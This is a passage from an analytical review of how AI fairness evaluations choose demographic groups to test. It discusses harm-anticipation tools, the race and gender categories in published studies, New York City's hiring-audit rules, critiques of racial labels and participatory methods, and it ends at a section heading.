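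The model then wrote short scenarios that combined each stakeholder with each of five kinds of bias, such as training data that leave out part of the population. The judges read a scenario and picked up to two harms from a fixed list. When the hiring program's training data left people out, 58% of the answers about applicants included a lost opportunity, as did 68% of those about the company, which could miss good candidates. Stereotyping was the most common choice for marginalised groups of applicants, at 47%.

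The judges were GPT-4 and 251 students at two European universities, mostly in computer science. The students had attended an hour's lecture on bias and harm, and there was no comparison group that listed harms without ECHO. Each scenario got only about 16 answers. Tantalaki and colleagues ran eight tests of whether different biases led to different choices of harm, and five met their lenient significance threshold of 0.10. Only one result, for marginalised groups of patients (p = 0.001), would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests, which lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.006. Some students picked "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence. The study provides reasonable evidence of the harms students associate with biased systems but only weak evidence of what happens to applicants.

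ECHO also helps less with demographic groups than its detailed tables suggest. It lists "marginalised applicant groups" as a single row, and a team can't calculate an error rate for that row until someone specifies who belongs in it.

### Learning from past incidents

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) relies more heavily on past incidents, using a collection of 2,034 AI incidents and 10,443 AI products. GPT-4o describes each product and incident by features such as technology, field of use and target users. A separate ranking model scores how relevant each incident is to a new product, based on matching features and similar wording. The user sees the top five incidents, with generated scenarios of how something similar could happen with the new product. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, for example, RiskLens suggested a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other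 people's private conversations.

The researchers compared this ranking with a simpler one based only on similar wording. GPT-4o judged the RiskLens incident more relevant in 212 of 246 pairs, or 86.2%. The same model had also supplied the features and relevance scores used to train the ranking, so its judgments were not fully independent. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of the 50 pairs the researchers checked, which offers some reassurance. But both judged whether an incident seemed relevant, not whether the product later failed in that way.

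In the user study, 21 graduate students and researchers familiar with AI drew up a plan for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens, and then revised the plan if they wished. They rated their revised plans higher on all eleven qualities in the questionnaire, including completeness and confidence. Only the participants rated the plans, and no comparison group spent the same time thinking without the tool. People would probably prefer their revised plan after another hour of work, even without RiskLens.

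The study's original features included a product's target users but omitted vulnerable people whom it might affect. Two participants raised vulnerable groups while drawing their first plans, before they had seen any recommendations. Tang and colleagues added this feature and twelve others and retrained the ranking, which then won 91.4% of its comparisons. They had also changed the judging criteria, so the rise from 86.2% does not show how much the ranking improved. The feature for vulnerable groups had only the fifteenth-largest weight among the 21 features in the retrained ranking.

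Real incidents make a risk harder to dismiss as imaginary. One participant said the incidents turned a gut feeling into something more defensible. But an incident database includes only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so it probably shares the bias of teams that choose groups to test for based on bad publicity. If rejected applicants never learn that a program misread their CVs, for example, the database will have no record of it.

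### People who think the review does not apply

A list of affected people is useful only if the team reads it. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings at an organisation that was trying to introduce responsible AI (RAI) reviews. Its governance team offered templates, training and personal coaching. One data scientist still skipped the fairness section, and another team filled in its forms afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked someone else about possible concerns, that person immediately answered, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project."

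The researchers suspected that people saw no fairness problem in projects that did not obviously involve race or gender partly because they had heard so much about both in the news. So they built a tool that writes more surprising stories. It generates both obvious and unexpected stakeholders, gives them demographic characteristics, and writes a story about a harm to each. It then discards the more typical stories and picks the two most severe of those left. In one story, software for scheduling repairs keeps delaying maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until a disabled employee gets trapped inside.

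They tested the tool with 29 practitioners, each of whom assessed a project of their own. Everyone did a first task without stories, based on one of Microsoft's fairness goals. For a second goal, the researchers randomly gave some participants the surprising stories and others ordinary ones that GPT-4o had written from a single simple prompt. The average results were:

| | Ordinary stories | Surprising stories |
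|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

This is the best-controlled comparison of the tools described here. The study's advertisements did not stress responsible AI, and the researchers screened applicants for people who did not already prioritize it. They note that earlier evaluations of such tools did not control for participants' motivation, and they suspect that tools like AHA! and Farsight work better for people who already care about responsible AI. Five of their 29 participants turned out to be committed advocates, and the kind of story made little difference to the harms those five identified.

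Participants who got the ordinary stories listed slightly fewer harms than they had managed alone, and several only skimmed the text. One asked, "can I just copy and paste it." Generated examples did not help by themselves, so a chatbot's list won't necessarily broaden a team's thinking.

### Whether a longer list is a better one

Nahar and colleagues counted harms and categories of harm and found that the surprising stories gave people more varied ideas, but they did not check whether the ideas were right. Nor did the studies of ECHO and RiskLens compare people's predictions with how a product performed for different groups. The surprising stories warrant some caution because the tool selects for surprise and severity, and neither makes a harm more likely. GPT-4o rated 89% of the surprising stories relevant to the product, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones.

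A longer list can even lead to a worse choice when testing is expensive. Suppose that a product works badly for three groups. One team lists five groups, two of which are among the three, and tests all five. It finds two gaps. Another team generates a list of thirty that includes all three affected groups, but it too can afford only five tests. If it picks five at random, the expected number of affected groups it tests is

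5 × 3/30 = 0.5.

The second team does better than the first only if it can rank its list well enough to get all three groups into the top five. Real teams don't pick at random, but as the workshops in the previous section showed, they often disagree about the ranking, and commercial pressure affects it. If a team's data already include everyone's group, it can test all thirty groups with little extra work. It then has to allow for chance, because thirty tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce an average of 1.5 false alarms if there were no real gaps.

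A better trial would use products in which researchers have already measured gaps between groups. Teams that did not know the results would choose a fixed number of groups to test, some with a tool and some without, and the researchers would count how many of those gaps each team's choices covered. This would measure whether a tool helps teams choose which groups to test, not just list more of them. It would miss gaps that nobody had measured, though interviews with affected people might reveal some of these.

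Generated lists can also repeat the familiar groups. Nahar and colleagues found that simple prompts to GPT-4o often produced stories only about race and gender, though newer models may do better. People write similar lists. Microsoft's *Harms Modeling* page, for example, gives children, older adults, LGBTQ+ people and ethnic minorities as examples of marginalised populations. These groups belong on many lists, but a list like that could easily miss people who trained abroad or took a career break, even though a CV program might have specific trouble with them.

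Defenders can reply that the lists are only meant to start a discussion. Similarly, Microsoft's later *RAI Assessment Template* warns that an assessment can't certify that a system is completely fair and is meant to help produce a list of work to do. Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* toolkit includes a game in which players write product reviews from a stakeholder's point of view, an exercise that must have some purpose beyond producing accurate reviews.

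The experience of one participant in the study of surprising stories gives this reply some support. The participant, who worked on software that generates code, spent two minutes on the first task and listed no harms, because the usual examples of bias seemed unrelated to code. At first the stories seemed "very implausible", but while arguing with them, the participant recognised that the software might work less well on code written by people who don't use English. That gave the team a specific group to test for, even though the participant had not believed the story that prompted the idea. The participant who wanted to copy and paste had also received a list of possible harms, but did not argue with it.

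## Which categories published evaluations use and how they are criticised

Published evaluations rarely compare less familiar groups, such as programmers who don't use English. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI from 2020 to 2024 and found that 66 of them (90%) grouped people by at least one demographic factor.

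| What the groups differed in | Studies (of 73) |
|---|---|
| Sex | 49 (67%) |
| Race or ethnicity | 47 (64%) |
| Age | 26 (36%) |
| Region or nationality | 7 (10%) |
| Any socioeconomic factor, such as insurance, income or education | 14 (19%) |
| Any clinical factor, such as an existing disease | 10 (14%) |
| Any feature of the hospital or its equipment | 4 (5%) |
| Disability | 0 |

No study compared patients by how well they spoke English, although people the same researchers interviewed at Stanford's hospitals named this as a risk.

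The researchers searched a database of medical papers for the phrase "bias mitigation" along with terms for AI and medicine. That phrase skews the results towards papers that propose a way to reduce bias, and testing such a method often requires only a convenient dataset with labelled groups. The review is therefore better evidence of researchers' habits than of what hospitals check before they buy a system.

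Mahamadou and colleagues suggest that nobody compared disabled and non-disabled patients because few datasets record disability. That is probably part of the reason, but missing data can't easily explain why nearly twice as many studies compared the sexes as compared age groups, since hospitals record age about as routinely as sex. Researchers may have copied earlier papers, or preferred sex because it is usually already recorded as two groups.

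The short list can miss failures. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a test of a breast-screening system that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. It performed fairly across the usual categories of race, ethnicity and age but did worse for certain kinds of image and disease. Clinical groups can also help explain demographic gaps. In other work they cite, fixing poor performance for women with dense breast tissue narrowed a gap that affected Black patients.

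### Fourteen ways to divide people by race

Two studies that both compare people by race may still compare different groups. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, examined 60 fairness papers that mentioned race, all from the 2018 to 2020 meetings of FAccT, a leading conference on the fairness of computer systems. Twenty-four never set out racial categories, and another 12 left the groups abstract for later users of the method to define. The remaining 24 named specific categories, using 14 different schemes between them.

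Eleven papers compared Black people with white people and included no other group. Three compared white people with everyone else, two compared Black people with everyone else, and two used skin tone. The eight papers with more than two groups used nine different categorisation schemes. No paper used the exact categories of the US census.

A Hispanic woman who is neither Black nor white would be left out of a comparison between Black and white people. She would be in the disadvantaged group if white people were compared with non-white people, and in the reference group if Black people were compared with non-Black people. Moving her between groups can change the size of the gap even when the system treats her the same each time. People of more than one race are even harder to place. Only three of the 24 papers explained how they handled them. One had a "mixed" group, one counted them as "other",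 and one left them out.

Fifteen of the 24 papers gave no reason for their categories. Mahamadou and colleagues overstate the finding when they cite this study as evidence that researchers often justified racial categories by the data available, since only four papers gave that reason. Available data may have determined the categories in many more papers, because researchers who reuse a column from an existing dataset may not notice that they are making a choice. Some of the stated reasons had little to do with race. One team merged race and ethnicity because the Los Angeles City Attorney's office had stored them together. Some algorithms could handle only two groups, so researchers reduced everyone to "white" and "not white". Another team had no demographic data and substituted the first two-valued column in its dataset, which may be enough to show that a program runs but not whether it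 is fair.

Fourteen schemes are not necessarily too many, since a study of Brazilian patients and a study of defendants in Florida probably should divide people differently. But readers can't tell whether researchers chose a scheme deliberately or inherited it. Abdu and colleagues also warn that a researcher with so many options could pick the scheme that makes the groups look equal. Their figures cover one conference in its first three years, and one person did all the coding. They note that the conference has since become more self-critical, so current papers may explain their choices more fully.

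### Lists taken from the law

Twenty-seven of those 60 papers described race as a legally protected characteristic, making this the most common description. Some of the 27 had no legal purpose. A protected characteristic is one on which a country's law forbids discrimination. In the United States, these include race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, age and disability. Mahamadou and colleagues counted 65 of the 73 healthcare studies as using protected characteristics.

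US law also influenced how evaluations compare groups. It distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Showing disparate impact requires comparing outcomes between groups, much like a disaggregated evaluation. As a rule of thumb, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, sees evidence of adverse impact when an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. Researchers have since applied the 80% threshold to systems unrelated to hiring.

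Taking the list of groups from the law has advantages, because legislators and courts have debated it in public and a product team can't quietly remove a group that would be awkward to test. But the list covers only the kinds of disadvantage that a legislature has recognised, which usually don't include income or fluency in English. Evaluators also follow the list selectively. US law protects disability as well as race, yet the healthcare studies compared people by race 47 times and never by disability.

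A list of groups based on legal duties is also vulnerable to changes of government. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the Trump administration is attacking a foundational protection that keeps hiring tests tied to what a job requires. Burrows considers the disparate-impact provisions crucial for workers screened by AI tools. A company that tests only for what a regulator might punish would have less reason to look for disparate impact if the government stopped pursuing it.

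### New York City's hiring audits

New York City requires bias audits of automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote to use a set list of sex and race categories. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the country. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and took the categories from those that employers must report to the EEOC (DCWP, 2023).

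Under the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the version in force in late 2025, the auditor compares people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by every combination of the two. The worked examples in the rule have two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, which makes 14 intersectional groups. For each group the auditor calculates

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate.

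For tools that give scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

One of the examples, in which a tool scored 168 people for "culture fit", shows why the combinations matter. Women have an impact ratio of 0.82, just above the EEOC's threshold, so an auditor who looked only at sex would have seen little cause for concern. The ratio is 0.65 for Asian people and only 0.33 for Asian women. That last figure is based on just 12 women, 3 of whom scored above the median, and part of the drop comes from comparing them with a higher-scoring group.

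The rule allows auditors to leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In another of the rule's examples, a tool screens 2,571 applicants, of whom 17 are Native American women. It selects seven of these women, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.789, the only ratio in the example below 0.80. Selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90, so an auditor has good reason to give the low figure little weight.

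However, because the threshold is a percentage, collecting more data does not get the group included. In an audit of a million applicants with the same mix, the auditor could leave out about 6,600 Native American women, more than enough for a reliable rate. The culture-fit example keeps a row for four Pacific Islander women because they make up 2.4% of the 168 people. A minimum number of people would make more statistical sense. The omission is less harmful than it could be, because the auditor must still justify it and publish the group's size and selection rate, which lets readers calculate the missing ratio themselves.

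For people whose sex or race the employer doesn't know, the auditor only has to report how many there are. The screening example has 250 of them, more than the Native American and Pacific Islander applicants combined.

These categories are a minimum. An auditor may add age or disability, but the rule doesn't require it, so a CV program like the one in the previous section could be audited and still reject suitable people who trained abroad. An employer also doesn't have to stop using a tool after a bad result. DCWP tells employers that the law requires no specific action after an audit, although other discrimination laws still apply. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, predicts more aggressive enforcement by the department and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More enforcement would probably lead to more audits that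 test for the same groups.

### Caste, and other factors a US list omits

An employer in Mumbai who copied New York's audit would learn very little from the racial part, because it would class almost every applicant as "Asian". The audit would also miss caste, a hereditary ranking that India's constitution bars the state from using to discriminate. Mahamadou and colleagues list caste in South Asia, and language and the urban-rural divide in Africa, as factors that matter locally but are missing from US frameworks.

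Suppose a firm in India trains a CV program on its past hiring decisions. The CVs don't state anyone's caste, but many Indian surnames suggest it, and a home district or school may too. If the firm's managers used to favour applicants from higher castes, the program could learn to give lower scores to Dalits, whom other Hindus traditionally treated as untouchable. An evaluator who compared only men's and women's scores might find no gap.

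An evaluator who adds caste to the list still has to decide which caste groups to use. The broad official categories that the Indian government uses to reserve jobs and university places are the obvious choice because many people already know theirs, but each category covers hundreds of communities of differing status. A program could treat some of those communities much better than others.

Even a shared label can mislead, as the engineer in Ecuador found with "Black". Evaluators also can't choose categories based only on where the product is sold. For instance, caste could affect decisions in a US company with many South Asian employees, even if nobody there had thought to record it.

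### Race as a status

Longer and more local lists of categories do not answer the objection that fairness researchers misunderstand what a racial category is. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) argues that race in the United States is a system of unequal statuses rather than a personal trait like blood type. On this view, a person's race is a position that other people and institutions assign, and it affects where the person can live and work.

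Two court cases from their history of US racial categories show what they mean. In 1922 the courts refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, because he was "clearly of a race which is not Caucasian". A year later they refused it to Bhagat Singh Thind, who was from India, accepting that he was Caucasian but deciding that he was not white. The courts changed the test between the two cases, and both men remained outside the privileged group.

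Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness methods usually store race as a column with a handful of values and treat those values as interchangeable. A rule requiring equal error rates, for example, treats a gap that harms white people the same as an equally large gap that harms Black people, although the second adds to a long history of disadvantage. Hanna and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to how institutions create racial inequality, as many public health researchers now do.

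When an institution has assigned people's race, an evaluator needs to know which institution did so and how. In the field's best-known dispute, over a program called COMPAS that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, nobody seems to have known how the labels were assigned. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS gave false alarms more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The racial labels came from a sheriff's office in Florida, and when Hanna and colleagues asked one of the journalists how the office had classified people, he didn't know. Other researchers have also reanalysed the same data. The uncertainty doesn't refute the finding, because the race that officials see in a defendant may affect how they treat him. It matters more for Hispanic defendants, since different officials could easily have recorded the same person differently.

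The idea of race as a status helps explain the failures of a lending program trained on data from decades of unequal lending. It is less useful for explaining why a camera underexposes dark skin, since the immediate cause is physical, though it may help explain why nobody tested the camera on darker-skinned people.

### Several measurements under one name

When researchers write that they "measured race", they could mean any of several things. Hanna and colleagues adapt a table by the sociologist Wendy Roth that matches each measurement to the questions it suits. In shortened form, it looks like this:

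| Measurement | How a researcher gets it | What it can help to study |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identified race | Ask the person, with or without a list of options | Disease rates, voting, attitudes |
| Observed race | Ask someone who has seen or spoken to the person | Discrimination by police, employers or landlords |
| Reflected race | Ask the person what race others take them to be | Discrimination as people perceive it |
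| Physical appearance | Rate or measure skin colour, hair or facial features | Discrimination based on looks |

Depending on the place, the race recorded in a police file may be the person's own answer, an officer's impression or a copy from another record, and the same person's race can differ between files in one jurisdiction. In 1960, the US census began asking people to identify their own race instead of having interviewers decide. Figures from before and after that change measure different things, even where the category has the same name.

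Evaluators often prefer self-identification because it respects people's own account of who they are. For some harms, though, it gives the wrong answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recruiters who see applicants' photographs reject 50% of the people they take to be Latino and 30% of those they take to be white. Of 100 applicants who identify as Latino, recruiters take 60 to be white. The rejection rate for people who identify as Latino is then

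(0.4 × 50%) + (0.6 × 30%) = 38%.

If recruiters take everyone who identifies as white to be white, the gap by self-identified race is 8 percentage points, compared with 20 by observed race. The 8-point gap is correct for Latino applicants on average, but it greatly understates how harshly recruiters treat those they recognise as Latino.

How people identify themselves can also change after events in their lives. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to describe themselves as lighter after their social position rose, and as darker after they lost a job or went to prison. A system that refuses loans or recommends prison could therefore slightly alter the labels later used to evaluate it. Recording self-identification before the decision avoids this.

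### Skin tone instead of race

*Gender Shades* describes racial labels as unstable and instead sorts faces by skin tone, using a six-point scale from dermatology. Another reason it gives for using skin tone is that default camera settings suit lighter skin. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) also describes the racial categories in computer-vision datasets as ill-defined and unstable.

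Skin tone is a sensible category for testing products that work from photographs, but it is a poor general replacement for race. At least one later paper nevertheless cited earlier work to justify using it that way. Skin tone can't explain why speech recognition fails more often for Black speakers, because audio doesn't record it. A light-skinned Black man might have no trouble unlocking his phone with his face but lose a job because a recruiter reacted to his name. Hanna and colleagues welcome the move to skin tone in computer vision but insist that researchers should not equate race with appearance. They also worry about datasets that record facial proportions, because racist science once used such measurements to judge character.

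### Gender and disability labels

Most evaluations that compare people by gender use two groups. In the New York rule's examples, the only sexes are male and female, so there is no row for an applicant who is neither. Microsoft's guide treats this sort of erasure by a product as a harm in itself, and an evaluator who uses only those two labels will have trouble detecting it.

Misgendering, which means treating someone as a gender they are not, can improve a product's score. Suppose a company tests software that guesses gender from photographs and gets its "correct" answers from people who look at the same photographs. If they and the software both take a transgender woman for a man, the evaluator records a success. Asking the people in the photographs for their gender would reveal the mistake. Hanna and colleagues remark that Gender Shades treated race with care but did not rethink gender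 in the same way.

In medicine, an evaluator may need information that neither label provides. The results of a program that interprets blood tests might depend on hormone levels, which can differ between two men if one is transgender. Recording hormone treatment would explain more errors than adding a third gender option.

Adding that option is still worthwhile, but the new group will often be too small for a reliable error rate, and in New York an auditor could leave it out if it made up less than 2% of the audit data. Some failures can be found without a large sample. For example, a tester can check in an afternoon whether a chatbot keeps using the pronouns a person has asked for.

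A single label for disability has the opposite defect, because it includes people with almost nothing in common as far as a given product is concerned. Imagine a voice assistant that fails on 40% of requests from people with speech impairments and 5% of everyone else's. If people with speech impairments make one in twenty of the requests from disabled users, the failure rate for disabled users as a whole is

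(0.05 × 40%) + (0.95 × 5%) = 6.75%.

The evaluator sees a gap of less than 2 percentage points and may well ignore it, even though the assistant is close to useless for some people. Grouping people by diagnosis isn't always better, because two people with the same condition may speak quite differently, and one person's speech may vary from day to day. It would make more sense to group people by how they speak for this product, and by whether they use a screen reader for a website. The evaluator would have to repeat this work for each product, which may be another reason, besides the lack of data, why disability is missing from the healthcare studies.

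### The cost of using a category and the cost of refusing it

Benthall and Haynes think that designers face a dilemma over race, even when they choose labels carefully. A designer who ignores race will build systems that reproduce racial inequality, because so much other information about people's lives is correlated with race. But using racial categories helps to preserve them, and the categories are themselves unequal.

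Using a demographic category can harm the people in it. A published gap can lead people to blame the group, concluding that Black women's faces are difficult rather than that the product fails on them. Hanna and colleagues describe how this happened in medicine, where researchers who used racial categories without explanation made differences seem natural and drew attention away from people's surroundings and how they were treated. An organisation must also assign each person a category and record it, and others can use those records for their own purposes. Facebook once sorted US users by "ethnic affinity", based on their activity on the site, and ProPublica found that advertisers could use this to keep housing adverts from Black, Hispanic and Asian people.

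Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) discuss risks to individuals and to whole communities. The community risks are harder to handle because a person who agrees to share her own details cannot consent for everyone else the categories affect.

Leaving demographic categories out of an evaluation also has drawbacks, because it removes the evidence of a system's failures without fixing them. COMPAS did not use race as an input, yet its false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants. Without racial labels, nobody could have shown this, and the developer could have kept quoting an overall accuracy figure. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* treats the choice not to use demographic data as having its own trade-offs.

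The danger of hiding disadvantage is better documented than the danger of entrenching inequality. Hidden disadvantage affects identifiable people, and evaluators can often measure it. The evidence that categories entrench inequality comes mostly from censuses, courts and medical research, and none of these writers measured whether fairness evaluations have the same effect. A single evaluation probably does little to change how people think about race, but thousands that use the same few categories might do more, as a national census can. This evidence supports using categories carefully more than it supports giving them up. Hanna and colleagues similarly accept racial classification as an important tool for comparing results after the fact.

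Benthall and Haynes propose using an algorithm to look for segregation in data about where people live and whom they know, without using racial labels. Developers would then check and correct how their system treats the groups the algorithm found. A bank, for instance, could compare its error rates across sets of neighbourhoods whose residents rarely mix.

Hanna and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this substitute for race. Race still affects people's lives, so replacing it avoids the problem instead of measuring it. Segregated housing may be a poor guide to discrimination in courts or at work. And people would probably read the new groups as races, as many customers of genetic-testing companies do with their ancestry results. The discovered groups would also be hard for their members to use, because a woman who can complain that a bank discriminates against Black customers is unlikely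 to know which discovered group she belongs to.

An evaluator can sometimes avoid the dilemma because the fault is clear without comparing groups. Hanna and colleagues cite a survey of police forces in 13 US jurisdictions that used software to predict crime. In nine of them, the software used data from periods when the force was under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. An evaluator can object to that without comparing error rates by race, and a finding of equal error rates could make the software look acceptable.

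### Choosing and recording labels more carefully

The easiest remedy is for evaluators to write down what they did. *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) offers a framework, CIRCSheets, for documenting why someone chose a set of racial categories and how people were assigned to them. Abdu and colleagues add that every justification should explain why the categories are relevant to the setting. A short note on the Florida data could have recorded who classified the defendants, which categories they could choose from, and how they classified people of more than one race.

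Documenting the categories lets other researchers repeat the analysis with different groups, though it doesn't fix a bad category. If the evaluator writes the documentation before seeing the results, it also becomes harder to pick whichever scheme gives the smallest gap.

Hanna and colleagues also ask researchers to match what they measure to the process that might cause the harm. This could mean measuring skin tone for a camera, dialect for a speech recogniser, and observed race for a recruiter looking at photographs. The advice is most useful when the evaluator already suspects a cause, but many exploratory evaluations start without one.

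A closer match can also leave out something people need to know. If a phone company records only its callers' dialects, it may learn why its speech recogniser fails but not whether Black customers get worse service overall, which a regulator or customer is likely to ask. Recording race as well answers both questions, and Hanna and colleagues recommend several measures of race where possible. These additions make the form longer and create more small groups.

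Another remedy is to let people see and correct their own labels. This works well for a record that is supposed to contain self-identification, such as a hospital file in which a receptionist guessed a patient's ethnicity. But corrections would spoil a measure of observed race. If a recruiter took an applicant for white, the applicant's correction does not change what the recruiter believed, so the evaluator should store the two separately. Corrections will also be uneven, because people who distrust the organisation may never look at their file. The evaluator therefore needs to know which labels are people's own answers and which are other people's guesses.

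People can also correct a label only to an option the form offers. An applicant who is neither male nor female can't correct a company's record that says male if the only alternative is female. A blank field solves this for the applicant, but the evaluator then has to decide which written answers to group together before calculating any error rates.

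## What affected people add when they help choose the groups

People who fill in a form can also help decide which options it offers. Participatory methods bring the people affected by a system into its design or evaluation. Participants can help decide whether to build the system, which groups to protect, which fairness measure to use and how large a gap between groups is tolerable.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons for involving affected people. The practical reason is that they may know things the team doesn't, so the system should turn out better. The moral reason is that people deserve a say in what affects them, even if the system turns out the same. An evaluator has to treat the two differently. A hospital can test a patient's prediction that a tool will fail people who take a certain drug, but no test can settle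 whether she is right that a gap of 5 percentage points is too large, because that is a judgement about fairness.

### Degrees of control

Delgado and colleagues sort participation into four modes, according to how much people can decide. Here is how each might work if the money-transfer platform in the earlier example involved its senders:

| Mode | What the platform does | What senders can decide |
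|---|---|---|
| Consult | Surveys senders about the mistakes that worry them | Nothing directly, because the team interprets their answers |
| Include | Asks senders to discuss groups and measures that the team has listed | Which of the team's options they prefer |
| Collaborate | Draws up the options together with senders | Which groups and measures are on the list |
| Own | Hands the evaluation over to senders | How to run it, what gap is tolerable and whether to use the detector at all |

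The mode of participation can differ from one decision to the next. A platform could let senders choose every group and still refuse to discuss whether it should hold transfers automatically. Delgado and colleagues argue that people should be able to see how much control a project offers, but not that every project should hand over control.

### Eleven groups at one hospital system

Mahamadou and colleagues, whose review found that published healthcare studies mostly compare the same few groups, also looked at what happens when researchers consult the people involved. Between August 2024 and January 2025, they spoke to people about three prediction tools that Stanford Health Care was considering. They report 28 interviews, but this is the number of participants. They interviewed 20 people individually and met the other 8, all patients, in two focus groups. The participants were 11 patients,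 8 clinicians who might use the tools, and 9 people who had developed, proposed or supplied them.

LabAlert predicts whether a patient's next laboratory result will be stable, so that doctors can skip tests they don't need. HeartRead looks for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that affects about one person in 500, in the electrical trace of a heartbeat. SendOff predicts which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days, to help decide who gets extra support after discharge. The interviewers asked outright whether any groups were more likely to be harmed than others, and the answers produced 11 groups:

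| Tool | Group at risk | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| LabAlert | Patients on drugs that prevent blood clots | A clinician |
| LabAlert | Patients with a low platelet count | The same clinician |
| LabAlert | Patients having chemotherapy | The same clinician |
| LabAlert | Patients on dialysis | Another clinician |
| LabAlert | Patients with shorter or longer stays | A developer |
| LabAlert | Patients with cancer, heart disease or sepsis | Another developer |
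| HeartRead | Young Black athletes | A developer |
| SendOff | Patients with limited English | A clinician and a patient focus group |
| SendOff | Poor patients, including those without insurance or stable housing | Patients, clinicians and developers |
| SendOff | Patients from outside Stanford | A patient |
| SendOff | Patients who are frail or have diabetes, mental illness or weak immunity | A developer |

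The clinician who raised dialysis explained that dialysis patients' results fluctuate more than other people's. LabAlert would probably never classify them as stable, so it would give no alert and doctors would keep drawing blood unnecessarily. The same clinician could not think of any way the tool would be unfair to racial minorities. A hospital that compared patients only by race could therefore have found no unfairness in LabAlert without ever checking how it worked for dialysis patients.

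A developer of HeartRead suggested testing it on young Black athletes. T-wave inversion, a feature of the heart trace, can suggest disease in someone of northern European ancestry but be normal in a young Black football player. HeartRead might therefore send healthy athletes for scans they don't need. A comparison of Black and white patients could easily miss this problem, because most Black patients are not young athletes.

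The risk to patients with limited English starts after they leave hospital. One patient said they might have trouble working out which medicines to collect from the pharmacy. Mahamadou and colleagues add that some will return because they couldn't follow English instructions, even though their illness has not got worse. If the records don't reflect this, SendOff may rate them as low-risk, and the extra support may go to someone else. To check, the hospital would compare what share of returning patients SendOff had flagged in each language group, but hospitals do not reliably record patients' preferred language.

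These risks are predictions, and Mahamadou and colleagues did not measure a gap for any of the 11 groups. The closest evidence to a measurement is the developer's remark that earlier versions of SendOff had done worse for frail patients and the other groups in the last row. The interviewers asked for groups at risk, so they were almost certain to hear of some. A better comparison would be to have the tools' developers write their own list first, then count the groups the interviews added.

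Patients helped raise only three of the 11 groups, all of them for SendOff. Clinicians and developers thought of the rest. This is unsurprising for LabAlert, where spotting the problem takes medical training, whereas SendOff concerns going home, which patients know better than anyone. The case studies are good evidence for asking several kinds of people, but weaker evidence that affected people have special insight.

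### Non-experts and a credit model

Three studies from the University of Glasgow and the technology company Fujitsu gave people without AI training more to decide. All three used the same 1,000 German credit records, each with 20 facts about an applicant, and a simple model that labelled applicants as good or bad risks with 76% accuracy. The participants stood in for people such a model might reject, but no bank would use their answers.

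In the first, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, fixed the factors in advance as age, gender and whether the applicant was a foreign worker. They asked 18 people, aged 18 to 47, to choose among eight measures, including these:

- Demographic parity compares the groups' approval rates.
- Conditional statistical parity compares approval rates among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having the same kind of job.
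- Counterfactual fairness asks whether a person would get the same decision if, say, only her gender were different.
- Consistency asks whether the applicants most similar to her get the same decision as she does.

Each participant spent an hour one-on-one with a researcher, using an interactive display to rank three measures and set the largest gap they would accept. Seven people ranked conditional statistical parity first, six chose counterfactual fairness and five chose consistency, counting two people who had ties. Nobody put demographic parity first, although it is the most widely used measure in fairness research. One participant with a management job wanted to be compared with other managers, because mixing everyone together seemed to introduce a different kind of discrimination.

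On average, participants would accept a gap of 9.28 percentage points between groups, with individual answers from 0 to 30. Luo and colleagues describe this as stricter than the law expects, but that depends on the approval rate, because US regulators' 80% rule of thumb limits the ratio between groups' approval rates, not the difference. If a lender approves 70% of the best-treated group, the rule allows a rate as low as 56% for another group, a gap of 14 points. If it approves only 20%, the rule allows 16%, a gap of 4 points, which is stricter than the participants' average.

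They also accepted larger gaps for intersectional groups, with an average of 13 points. One participant reasoned that considering more factors should allow more leeway. Small groups give noisy results, which is a statistical reason for some leeway, but the participant didn't give that reason. Allowing a larger gap for older women than for women overall would also excuse the failures that intersectional comparisons are meant to find.

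### From choosing measures to choosing people

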